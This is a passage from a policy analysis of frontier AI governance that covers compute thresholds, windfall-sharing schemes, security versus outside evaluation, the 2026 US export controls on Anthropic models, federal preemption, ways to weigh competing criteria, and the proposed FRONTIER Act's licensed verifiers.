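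This makes the position of the threshold crucial. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which leaked to the press in October, set it at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026), about 100 times the proposed threshold.

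Sacks is right that a fixed compute threshold covers more developers over time. If a start-up that now trains with 10^24 operations doubled its computing power every year, it would cross 10^25 in a little over three years. Congress could tie the threshold to the compute used to train frontier models, or add a revenue test, as California does for its heavier duties.

An exemption for small companies also exempts any dangerous models they build. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds based on a developer's size may miss important companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Duties that increase in steps, like the size tiers in the federal FRONTIER Act, reduce this problem but do not remove it. Regulators can therefore use the exemption to answer the objection that regulation crushes start-ups, but only to the extent that they accept some risk from those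 companies.

Safety advocates accused Anthropic of nearly the opposite. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill puts the company's business interests first and could forestall stronger regulation. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

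The two accusations are compatible. A law could burden start-ups with paperwork while giving the government little power over the largest developers, which would suit an incumbent well. Anthropic's motives are hard to establish, but anyone can read a bill to see whom it covers, what compliance would cost them and what it would let the government stop.

Sacks prefers product liability to approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The European Union's new strict liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026. Under liability, developers don't have to wait for approval, and careful ones pay little until something goes wrong. But liability is weakest against the largest disasters, which are the main reason for reviewing frontier models before release.

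### Evidence from European privacy law

Regulation can unintentionally favour large firms, because customers may prefer a supplier that looks legally safe. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied this after the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018. They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 websites and recorded which outside vendors each one used for services such as advertising, audience measurement and hosting.

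One week after enforcement began, the average website had cut its number of vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. The vendor market also became 17% more concentrated on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose from 146 to 171, which is like going from 68 equal-sized firms to 58. Concentration among advertising vendors rose 25%. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9% of the time.

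By the end of 2018, both overall measures had returned to their earlier levels. Advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most, still had 6.3% fewer vendor connections and was 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have relaxed once they saw that nobody was enforcing the rules. The recovery therefore doesn't show that the effect of a well-enforced law would fade. The use of vendors had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, so they put more weight on the sudden change in the first week. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found rising concentration.

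The finding transfers only partly to frontier AI. The GDPR applied to websites and vendors of all sizes, whereas SB 53 puts its main duties on a few of the largest developers. SB 53's direct costs should therefore slightly help their smaller competitors. The GDPR also made websites responsible for sharing data with vendors, which gave them a reason to keep the best-known vendors. SB 53 puts no such responsibility on a developer's customers.

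The study is more relevant to rules that make a hospital or bank responsible for the AI it buys. Such a customer might choose a large developer with an audit certificate over an exempt start-up without one, even if the start-up's model was just as safe. Letting small developers volunteer for a cheap, publicly funded audit would help them compete for those customers. Johnson and colleagues measured market shares rather than prices or quality, so their study doesn't show whether the websites' users were worse off.

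### Agreeing to share before anyone has won

Even an efficient regime may leave most of the gains with a few people. Bostrom and colleagues note that income from capital has always been less evenly spread than income from wages, and that AI able to replace most workers would shift income from wages to capital. A simple example shows how much easier it is to agree on sharing the gains before anyone knows who will receive them.

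Suppose ten developers each have a 1-in-10 chance of making a windfall of $1 trillion, and exactly one of them will. If all ten promise now to give away 10% of it, the promise costs each of them, on average,

0.1 × 10% × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

The public is certain to receive $100 billion. If nobody discusses sharing the gains until one developer has won, that developer must pay the full $100 billion and has a strong reason to resist.

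Bostrom and colleagues also consider a country so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. Increasing its contribution from nothing to 0.1% would matter far more than increasing it from 0.1% to 10%. They conclude that an early agreement should focus on guaranteeing that the country gives something, which is also easier to negotiate than a large share.

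This reasoning weakens as likely winners emerge, because a company that expects to win has less to gain from pooling its risk with others. When Bloomberg reported the $65 billion figure, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. The commitment would also have to be legally binding, with someone outside the company entitled to enforce it, because a developer rich enough to owe $100 billion could afford to fight the obligation in court for years.

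### Three ways to share

The main proposals differ in whom they help and when.

| Instrument | Who receives money | What triggers payment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Workers who move to lower-paid jobs | A fall in salary | People who find no job |
| Capital accounts | Everyone given an account | Returns on investments | Small accounts yield little |
| Windfall commitment | Anyone the agreement names, possibly worldwide | Extremely high profits | Pays nothing if profits stay ordinary |

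Wage insurance makes up the difference between a worker's old and new salaries. Someone who went from $80,000 to $55,000 would receive $25,000 a year under full coverage. Amodei favours it because it encourages people to change careers even when the first new job pays less. It suits a period in which AI eliminates some jobs and creates others. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, many people would have no new salary to top up. He thinks governments would then probably need to provide long-term income support, paid for by taxing AI companies or capital gains.

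Amodei also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone investments that grow if companies prosper. People who lost income from work because of automation would still gain from it as owners. But an account of $10,000 earning 5% a year yields only $500. Replacing a $50,000 salary at that rate would take $1 million per person, so the accounts would have to start early or be very large.

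Amodei accepts that measures to protect employment may be costly and inefficient, because he expects productivity gains to offset the cost. This offset depends on growth arriving at about the same time as the job losses. If AI displaced workers quickly but raised output slowly, governments would have to pay for the measures before they had the tax revenue.

A windfall commitment is a developer's binding promise to give away part of its profits above a very high level. It costs nothing unless the developer becomes enormously profitable, so it hardly discourages investment now. But those profits may never appear. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, suggests that competition may pass most of the economic value on to users. People with access to AI would then gain from cheap services, but people without access would receive nothing from the commitment.

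It is also the only one of the three that could easily reach people in countries without AI companies to tax. Wage insurance and capital accounts are national programmes, so a villager in Azerbaijan would depend on what her own government could afford. But $100 billion divided among eight billion people is only $12.50 each. Giving it all to the poorest tenth would raise that to $125 a person.

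## Where the criteria conflict, and ways to choose

A measure that helps a regime meet one governance criterion can make it do worse on another. When a developer lets almost nobody near its model weights, they are harder to steal, but it is harder for others to check the developer. An official with the power to halt a model within hours can also use that power for a bad reason. Good design reduces most of these conflicts but rarely removes them, so governments also need a way to decide how much of one criterion to give up for another.

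### Security and outside access

Independent checking conflicts with security because it gives more people access to a model's weights, and anyone with access could leak them or have their login stolen. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A government that agreed would have good reason to be strict about outside access, because a developer can admit a checker later but can never recover stolen weights.

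However, outsiders also need to check a developer's security. METR's staff found new vulnerabilities both times they attacked a developer's internal monitoring. If a company keeps such testers out for security reasons, the public has to rely on the company's own claims about its security.

How much danger checkers add depends on how they work. Suppose 500 employees can reach the weights, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak in a year is

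1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

Admitting 20 evaluators under the same controls raises this to about 41%. Limiting access to 100 employees and the 20 evaluators lowers it to about 11%, so a developer worried about leaks should first restrict access among its own staff. Sending a copy of the weights to the evaluators' office would be much riskier, because thieves could then attack whichever building was easier to enter.

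The best compromise is therefore to have the checkers run their tests on the developer's computers, so that they get the results without taking a copy of the weights. Because the developer controls those computers, the checkers also need a way to confirm that the model they are testing is the one the developer uses.

Nationality is harder to deal with. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, concludes that giving someone access to model weights probably counts as releasing technology. American law can treat such a release to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. The Commerce Department's June 2026 controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could have access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

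The think tank CEPA points out that Britain had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Under the letter, British testers would have needed a licence to examine the model again. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that a control on weights could also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government. A standing licence for named evaluators from allied countries would solve most of these access problems, if the government trusted its allies.

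### One project or several

Having fewer AI projects may improve safety, but it also concentrates power. *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock's essay on how governments should prepare for AI, mentions influential proposals on each side of this trade-off. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the US government will eventually have to prohibit private work on the most transformative systems and run a single project of its own, like the Manhattan Project. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up defensive technologies to avoid a closed, centralised future.

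A simple calculation shows the appeal of a single project. If five projects each have an independent 5% chance of making a disastrous mistake, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%.

A single, equally careful project would carry a 5% risk. It would not need to cut testing short to beat a domestic rival, and the government would have only one set of weights to guard. A monopoly might become careless without competitors to expose its errors, but its risk would have to rise more than fourfold to cancel the advantage.

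The more serious objection is that a single project, if it succeeds, deliberately creates exclusive access to far superior AI, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list as one of the ways a few people could seize a country. Whoever commands the project might face no organisation able to resist them.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the British research organisation Forethought, compares the two arrangements and finds the safety benefits of merging less certain than they first appear. A merger would end the race between Western companies but might lead China to speed up, and a single project would be a more attractive target for spies even if it had better defences. Forethought was more confident that merging would concentrate power, and tentatively concluded that it would do more harm than good.

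An international monopoly is meant to prevent both a race with China and domination by one country. Member states would jointly own the only project allowed to train models above a certain capability, and all could use the results. But they would have to verify that nobody was running a secret project, and deal with any member that wanted to leave. Rost notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. A country leaving an AI monopoly could take its scientists' knowledge with it. If the monopoly held together but a few people gained control of it, no outside power would be left to oppose them.

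Separating the building of models from their use would ease the conflict. One or two closely supervised projects could do the most dangerous training, and courts, legislatures, companies and allied governments could all use the finished models. This would prevent exclusive access, but the builders could still train a secret loyalty into the models, so outsiders would also have to inspect the training data.

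### Speed and legitimacy

Public comment periods and appeals are slow partly because they give people time to object. An AI emergency may leave no time for these procedures. Much of the intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, took place within 13 hours.

The June controls on Anthropic's models show how fast a government can act if it skips these steps. Rozenshtein explains that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Anthropic withdrew both models within hours of receiving its letter. The Transformer opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

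If the danger was as grave as officials believed, waiting two months for comments would have been absurd, and publishing the details could have helped criminals. But following procedure also helps officials catch mistakes. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the action had a factual basis. Officials might have heard such objections before acting if they had consulted even a small panel of security-cleared experts.

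Much of the slow work can happen before an emergency. Firefighters can break down a door without a vote because the law already defines when they may do it. A legislature could likewise define an AI emergency, name the official who may act and limit how long an order lasts. The official could then act within hours, and a court could review the decision within days.

Delay and secrecy are not always responses to an emergency. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for examining frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The administration finalised the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that it had not been published. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto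 AI* which models it covered. Parts of a testing plan may need to stay secret, but it is hard to see how listing the kinds of models it covers would be dangerous.

The heads of two frontier developers balance speed and authority differently, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from its first day. Hassabis's body could probably start sooner, because voluntary reviews need no new powers, but it would have little authority over a developer that refused. Amodei's agency would have that authority, but Congress would have to create it first.

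### Stopping power and arbitrary government

The US government intervened twice in access to frontier models in the summer of 2026. In both cases the danger was plausible, and the government acted without a statute written for the purpose.

The June 2 executive order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. The letter to Anthropic followed ten days later. Officials had first asked the company to pause the release, without success, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

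The two sides disagree about the facts. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive* (2026) that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but officials could have checked this claim by giving those models the same task and publishing a summary of the results.

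The legal basis was also weak. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, yet it applied to foreigners of every nationality. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented and notes that nobody had explained why it covered only Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and the two were already in court over it. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but without a published standard, nobody outside the government could rule that out.

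The Commerce Department ended the export controls on June 30, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models*).

By then the government had also intervened at OpenAI, which on June 26 released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says this kind of process should not become the long-term default. AsiaOne reports that the administration had approved about 20 customers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected: "No law. No process. No oversight."

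After government tests and further meetings, OpenAI announced a general release for July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as approval from the administration. A White House official denied it, saying that no approval was required and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the arrangement was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The possibility of another such order can change how a company behaves, and courts cannot review an order that was never issued. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to agree, since it acknowledged that its tests could not capture every way people might use the model.

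People who want the government to have a strong power to stop developers can cite Anthropic's refusal to pause. A government that can only ask a developer to pause has no remedy if the developer refuses, and developers are most likely to refuse when a model is valuable. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and suggests that Congress may need to let presidents restrict a model temporarily.

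The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, predicts that any regulatory choke point will become "a tool of political power" for later administrations. It would rather developers voluntarily share new models with the Commerce Department's testing centre a few weeks before release. The Center for American Progress also fears political abuse. It warns that under secret rules, a president could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to a new model before an election, and exclude the Democratic National Committee.

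But voluntary sharing doesn't help when a developer refuses to cooperate. The events of June also weaken the argument that Congress can prevent abuse by not creating a stopping power. Just Security argued that courts would immediately block any permit scheme without plausible backing in a statute, yet officials found a trade law that worked long enough to take two models off the market. If a government can repurpose existing laws like this, a statute with clear limits may leave it with less arbitrary power than it has now.

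The Center for American Progress proposes mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to override an order. It would also have helped in June if an order had to name the dangerous ability and apply to every model that has it. The Commerce Department would then have had to restrict GPT-5.5 as well or explain how Fable 5 was different. Such a rule would make each order more disruptive but much harder to use against a single disliked company.

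### National rules and state rules

Subsidiarity favours leaving each decision to the lowest level of government that can make it effectively. In American AI policy, the dispute is over whether national law should preempt state law. In November 2025, President Trump demanded a single federal standard in place of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Senators had voted 99–1 that summer to strip a similar measure from a budget bill, and congressional leaders left another out of the yearly defence bill in December (Axios, 2025, *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*).

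States kept legislating, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase their laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

There is a strong case for national rules on frontier models because a developer sells the same model everywhere. If California makes a company change how it trains a model, Texans get the changed model too, even though they had no vote on it. Rost considers federal preemption appropriate for medical devices because they circulate nationally, as AI models do. A pandemic or cyberattack would also cross state borders.

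States have two good replies. First, Congress has passed no comparable law, so overriding theirs could leave nothing in their place. Second, having many lawmakers protects people when any one of them fails. Illinois, for example, added a yearly audit that California and New York had not required. If a federal agency became too close to the industry, or too willing to punish the president's critics, state officials could still act. Rost finds a similar benefit in letting each American state decide whether to use algorithmic sentencing tools, because no single failure can affect the whole country. The drawback is that nobody monitors the tools nationally.

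Several sets of rules are harder to obey when they contradict one another than when they only add requirements. A company can satisfy both California's 15-day deadline for incident reports and New York's 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours, though meeting the stricter deadline adds some cost. If one state required a company to publish a test result and another prohibited it, the company could not obey both. The three state laws on frontier models mostly add requirements without contradicting one another, so the claim that companies face an impossible patchwork of rules is weaker for these laws than for AI regulation in general.

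Congress could therefore set a national minimum and let states go further, as long as their rules did not conflict with it. The draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would instead impose a three-year override of state laws on developing AI models. Roll Call reports that the bill would leave state laws on the use of AI in place and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The expiry date would make such a mistake easier to correct, but three years is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

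An opinion article in Fortune (2026) warns that the fight over preemption could prevent Congress from passing any federal framework. But Democrats have since won majorities in both houses in the November elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law-firm alert, predicts a sharp rise in both state and federal legislation. More local regulators are useful only if they can do the work. Fourteen of the EU's 27 member states missed the deadline to name a national authority under the AI Act.

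### Adding up scores

A legislature that has reduced the conflicts as far as it can may still have to choose between regimes with different strengths. The most familiar method is a weighted sum. An analyst scores each regime on every criterion, multiplies each score by a weight for that criterion's importance, and adds up the results.

Rost's ratings of six oversight arrangements can serve as an example. Score "failing" as 0, "strained" as 1, "adequate" as 2 and "strong" as 3, and give all six dimensions equal weight. In the order legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience, the totals for nuclear inspection and the EU's AI Act are

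Nuclear inspection: 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 12

EU AI Act: 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 9.

Nuclear inspection wins clearly. But if the choice must also be at least "adequate" on corrigibility, the power to stop, nuclear inspection is ruled out because countries can leave the treaty and the inspectors cannot enforce anything without the UN Security Council. The AI Act still qualifies because authorities can withdraw products that break the rules.

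| Arrangement | Total out of 18 | Corrigibility score | At least "adequate" on corrigibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for AI medical devices | 13 | 3 | Yes |
| Nuclear inspection (analogy) | 12 | 1 | No |
| EU AI Act | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| Sentencing tools in US courts | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | 7 | 0 | No |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | 2 | 1 | No |

The totals look more precise than they are. Rost's ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank performance without measuring the distances between grades. They don't establish that "strong" is three times as good as "strained", so it would be meaningless to say that nuclear inspection is a third better than the AI Act.

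The totals depend on the numbers given to the four grades, but their order cannot reverse as long as better grades never get lower numbers and all dimensions count equally. If one lists each arrangement's six ratings from best to worst, nuclear inspection equals or beats the AI Act in every position, so its total cannot be lower. The same is true of every neighbouring pair in the table.

But equal weights are themselves a value judgement. If corrigibility has weight w and the other dimensions keep a weight of 1, nuclear inspection scores 11 + w and the AI Act scores 7 + 2w, so the AI Act ranks higher once w exceeds 4. The ranking now also depends on the distances between grades. If the grades count as 0, 1, 4 and 5, because the step from "strained" to "adequate" is the most important, the threshold falls to about 2.7.

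Some evidence also counts twice. The FDA's power to recall devices contributes to its ratings for both accountability and corrigibility. A larger problem is that adding up the ratings lets any strength make up for any weakness. Rost treats all six dimensions as necessary, and on that view a clear division of work between national and international bodies cannot compensate for having no way to stop anything.

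### Floors and strict priorities

A floor is a minimum score on one criterion, and a high score on another cannot make up for falling below it. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse gives a good argument for floors, though he does not use the term. He says that AI regulation needs three things to serve human rights: the practical ability to enforce rules, power over the technology itself, and a firm commitment to rights. He thinks China, the United States and the European Union each have at most two.

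Risse argues that effective enforcement without a commitment to rights produces repression. If so, better enforcement makes a regime that lacks this commitment worse. Adding up points for the three conditions can't capture this, because better enforcement raises the total whatever positive weights are used.

Floors also have a weakness, because one borderline judgement can decide whether an option is excluded. Rost rates the AI Act "adequate" on corrigibility, a rating that relies on enforcement bodies most member states have not yet built. If another analyst lowered the rating to "strained", the Act's total would fall only from 9 to 8, but the Act would fail the floor and be excluded.

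Setting too many floors can also rule out every option. None of the six arrangements is at least "adequate" on all six dimensions. Even the FDA falls short, because its resilience is strained. Floors are therefore best kept for failures that people could not correct later, such as a mass-casualty attack or a permanent seizure of power. Floors only rule regimes out, so the legislature still needs another method to choose among those that remain.

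Setting a strict order of priority goes further than setting a floor. It means comparing regimes on the most important criterion and using the next one only to break ties. Rawls ordered his principles of justice this way, putting basic liberties ahead of economic gains. The method is attractive because it doesn't let anyone trade away the top criterion a little at a time.

When corrigibility comes first, however, this method ranks the developers' voluntary commitments above Britain's AI Security Institute, by 1 to 0, even though the institute rates better on all five other dimensions. The result depends entirely on that one difference in ratings, which Rost accepts a reviewer could reasonably remove.

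If safety took strict priority over the other criteria, useful models would nearly always be prohibited, whatever their benefits, because almost any useful model carries some risk. A limit on acceptable risk avoids this by letting other criteria decide once a model is below the limit.

### Keeping options open

A government can also postpone the choice while making sure it will be able to choose later. Winter and Bullock call this "radical optionality". They assume that transformative AI might arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They also assume that it will eventually need some governance and that capable institutions take a long time to build. Their case depends most on this last assumption, because a government that could assemble a competent regulator in a month could safely wait until it needed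 one.

Winter and Bullock recommend that governments gather information from developers, protect whistleblowers, learn to test models before release and set voluntary standards for protecting model weights. They also recommend that governments write definitions that officials can update faster than a statute can be amended, and share what they learn with close allies. They expect taxpayers to bear nearly all of the cost and AI companies almost none.

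An example with invented numbers shows when this pays. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a serious danger will emerge. Strict rules now would prevent it at a cost of $20 billion, whether or not it would have emerged. Doing nothing would cost $200 billion if it did. Preparing would cost $1 billion now and, if the danger emerged, another $50 billion for the rules and for the damage done before they took effect. The expected costs, in billions of dollars, are

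strict rules now: 20

doing nothing: 0.2 × 200 = 40

preparing: 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.

Preparing is the cheapest choice here because the government can act in time to prevent most of the damage. If it acted so late that the $50 billion became $150 billion, the expected cost of preparing would rise to $31 billion, and strict rules now would be cheaper. Amodei's worry about slow legislatures applies here, because testing staff and secure offices are of limited use if Congress still needs three years to authorize action on their findings.

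Giving officials flexible powers in advance would fix that but bring back the danger of arbitrary government, because officials who can quickly redirect their authority towards a new threat can also quickly redirect it towards a political opponent. Optionality therefore postpones the conflict between stopping power and protection from government more than it resolves it.

The approach is most useful for identifying which decisions need the most caution. A government can let a preemption law expire or change a reporting deadline, but nobody can recall published weights, and a country that merged all its AI projects into one might find that the people in charge refused to split it up again. Someone who wanted to keep options open would demand much stronger evidence before publishing weights or merging projects, even though people on opposite sides of the safety debate tend to favour these steps.

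### What better tools could settle

One way to tell whether a conflict comes from poor tools or different values is to ask whether two people who agreed on all the facts would still disagree.

The conflict between security and access would mostly disappear if evaluators could examine a model thoroughly without being able to copy it, because someone who cared mainly about theft would then have little reason to keep them out. Researchers and engineers can work towards this. Risse makes a similar point about his three conditions, which a country could in principle meet together.

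Better tools would help only partly with speed and with stopping powers. A reliable test, agreed in advance, would have shown whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than its competitors, and officials could have run it in days. But how far to trust a president with the power to act on the result would still depend partly on evidence about how governments behave, and partly on whether one thinks it worse to leave a dangerous model running or to let officials shut down a harmless one.

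Tools can do less to resolve disputes over federal preemption of state laws. Legislators can remove contradictions between those laws, but Californians may want to accept less risk than Texans do. Since both get the same model, either one group has to live with the other's choice or both have to live with a compromise set in Washington.

The choice between one project and several involves the deepest difference in values. Suppose both people agree that a single project carries a 5% risk of a catastrophic accident and a 10% risk of a lasting dictatorship, and that several projects carry risks of 15% and 2%. Count a catastrophe as 1 unit of harm and a dictatorship as d units. The expected harm is 0.05 + 0.10d with one project and 0.15 + 0.02d with several, and the two are equal when

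d = 0.10 / 0.08 = 1.25.

Someone should prefer one project if they think a lasting dictatorship would be less than 1.25 times as bad as the catastrophe, and several if they think it would be worse than that. Better evidence could change the percentages but could not settle the value of d.

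## Enforcing several criteria through one regime

Once a legislature has decided how far to pursue each criterion, it still has to choose instruments, decide who operates them and build them in a workable order. Two results from economics explain why a single strong instrument, such as a pre-release test, is unlikely to be enough.

### Counting targets and instruments

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed in 1952 that a government with several independent targets generally needs at least as many independent instruments. Suppose a regulator scores developers on security, S, and on how easily outsiders can check them, C. Its only instrument is x, the strictness of its rules on who may handle model weights, and

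S = 2x and C = 10 − x.

The regulator wants S = 10 and C = 8. Setting x at 5 achieves the security target but leaves C at 5, while setting it at 2 achieves the checking target but leaves S at 4. A second instrument, y, solves the problem. Let y be the number of days that evaluators spend working on the developer's own computers, with each day adding a point to C and leaving S unchanged:

S = 2x and C = 10 − x + y.

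Now x = 5 and y = 3 meet both targets. The new instrument helps because it changes S and C in a different ratio from the old one. A rule that added four points to S and took two from C would have the same effect as raising x by 2, and the regulator still couldn't meet both targets.

Tinbergen's rule applies to exact targets, but a regime that only has to reach minimum scores can sometimes use fewer instruments, because one measure may raise several scores. For example, logs that an agent cannot alter help evaluators, courts and the engineers who have to halt it. A regime with seven criteria therefore doesn't need seven agencies. But safety tests don't compensate workers who lose their jobs to AI, and Anthropic accordingly published separate proposals in June 2026 on testing models and on job displacement.

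Tinbergen also assumed that governments know what their instruments do. The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that when the effects are uncertain, governments generally do better using several instruments, even for a single target, because the instruments' errors partly cancel out.

### The work that nobody grades

In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 multitask model, someone has several tasks, only some of which an employer or regulator can measure well. If the tasks compete for time, a stronger reward for the measured work draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity. If the unmeasured work matters enough, it may be best not to reward test scores at all, even if the test is accurate.

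Suppose a developer has 100 hours of expert time before a release. It can spend t hours preparing for a graded safety test and s hours on security work that nobody measures. The first hours on each task achieve the most, so let the value of each task be the square root of the hours spent on it. A developer that cares equally about both will maximise

√t + √s, where t + s = 100,

by spending 50 hours on each. A regulator then makes the developer's licence depend on the test, which triples the test's value to the developer. It now maximises 3√t + √s, which means spending nine times as long on the test as on security, or 90 hours and 10 hours.

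The test result, √t, improves by about a third. But if the public values both tasks equally, its total benefit falls from 14.1 to 12.6. Anyone who looked only at published test results would think the rule had made the model safer.

Even a rich company can add only so many hours by hiring, because security experts are scarce and a planned release date limits how much new staff can do. Grading security just as heavily would restore the even split. If a thorough security test is too expensive to run every time, the regulator could toss a coin before each release to decide which task to grade. Each task would then have the same expected reward, and the developer would go back to 50 hours on each, as long as it could not learn the result early.

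Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that measurable and unmeasurable tasks go to different people. A regulator could require a security team whose pay and budget do not depend on test results or release dates. Managers would still set that budget, so someone would have to check it.

Regulators have competing tasks too. The US Minerals Management Service collected revenue from offshore drilling and policed its safety. An agency can count the revenue it collects but not the disasters its inspectors prevent. The government broke up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

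### One licence or several regulators

A single licence with several conditions gives one agency the final decision. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to pass tests, protect the weights to a stated standard, keep secure logs and give evaluators access. The agency would see all the evidence and could settle conflicts between the conditions, for example by deciding how many evaluators may work near the weights.

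If the only penalty for breaking a licence condition is losing the licence, all the conditions depend on the same threat. Few officials would take a model away from millions of users because a report was a week late, and developers would soon learn which conditions they could ignore. A licence therefore needs smaller penalties as well, such as fines, extra inspections and temporary limits on particular uses.

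Separate regulators can specialise, and each has fewer tasks competing for its attention. In 1974, the US Congress split up an agency that had both promoted and regulated the nuclear power industry. Combining promotion with oversight is also a concern at the Commerce Department, which evaluates frontier models and promotes American business.

But separate regulators can give contradictory orders. A security agency might prohibit the outside access that a safety agency requires, and each might assume that the other is watching models used only inside the company. Giving every agency a veto also adds up the mistakes. If four agencies each wrongly block 5% of harmless models, and their mistakes are independent, together they block

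1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19%.

A reasonable compromise is to let one agency decide on releases and require it to consult other agencies. Competition, privacy and employment agencies can enforce their own laws without deciding on each release.

### Private evaluators with a government licence

Under "regulatory markets", the government sets the result it wants and licenses private organisations to achieve it. Developers must hire one of these organisations, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the idea for AI. Amodei would accept either this arrangement or testing by a government agency.

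The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925) comes close to a regulatory market. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23 with four colleagues from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license "independent verification organizations", or verifiers. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show independence from the AI industry and adequate methods.

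The largest developers would have to hire a verifier and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. This tier covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The verifier would examine models used internally as well as released ones, and report at least every six months. The government and the developer would receive each report at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to soften the findings beforehand. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to see whether it produced the same result.

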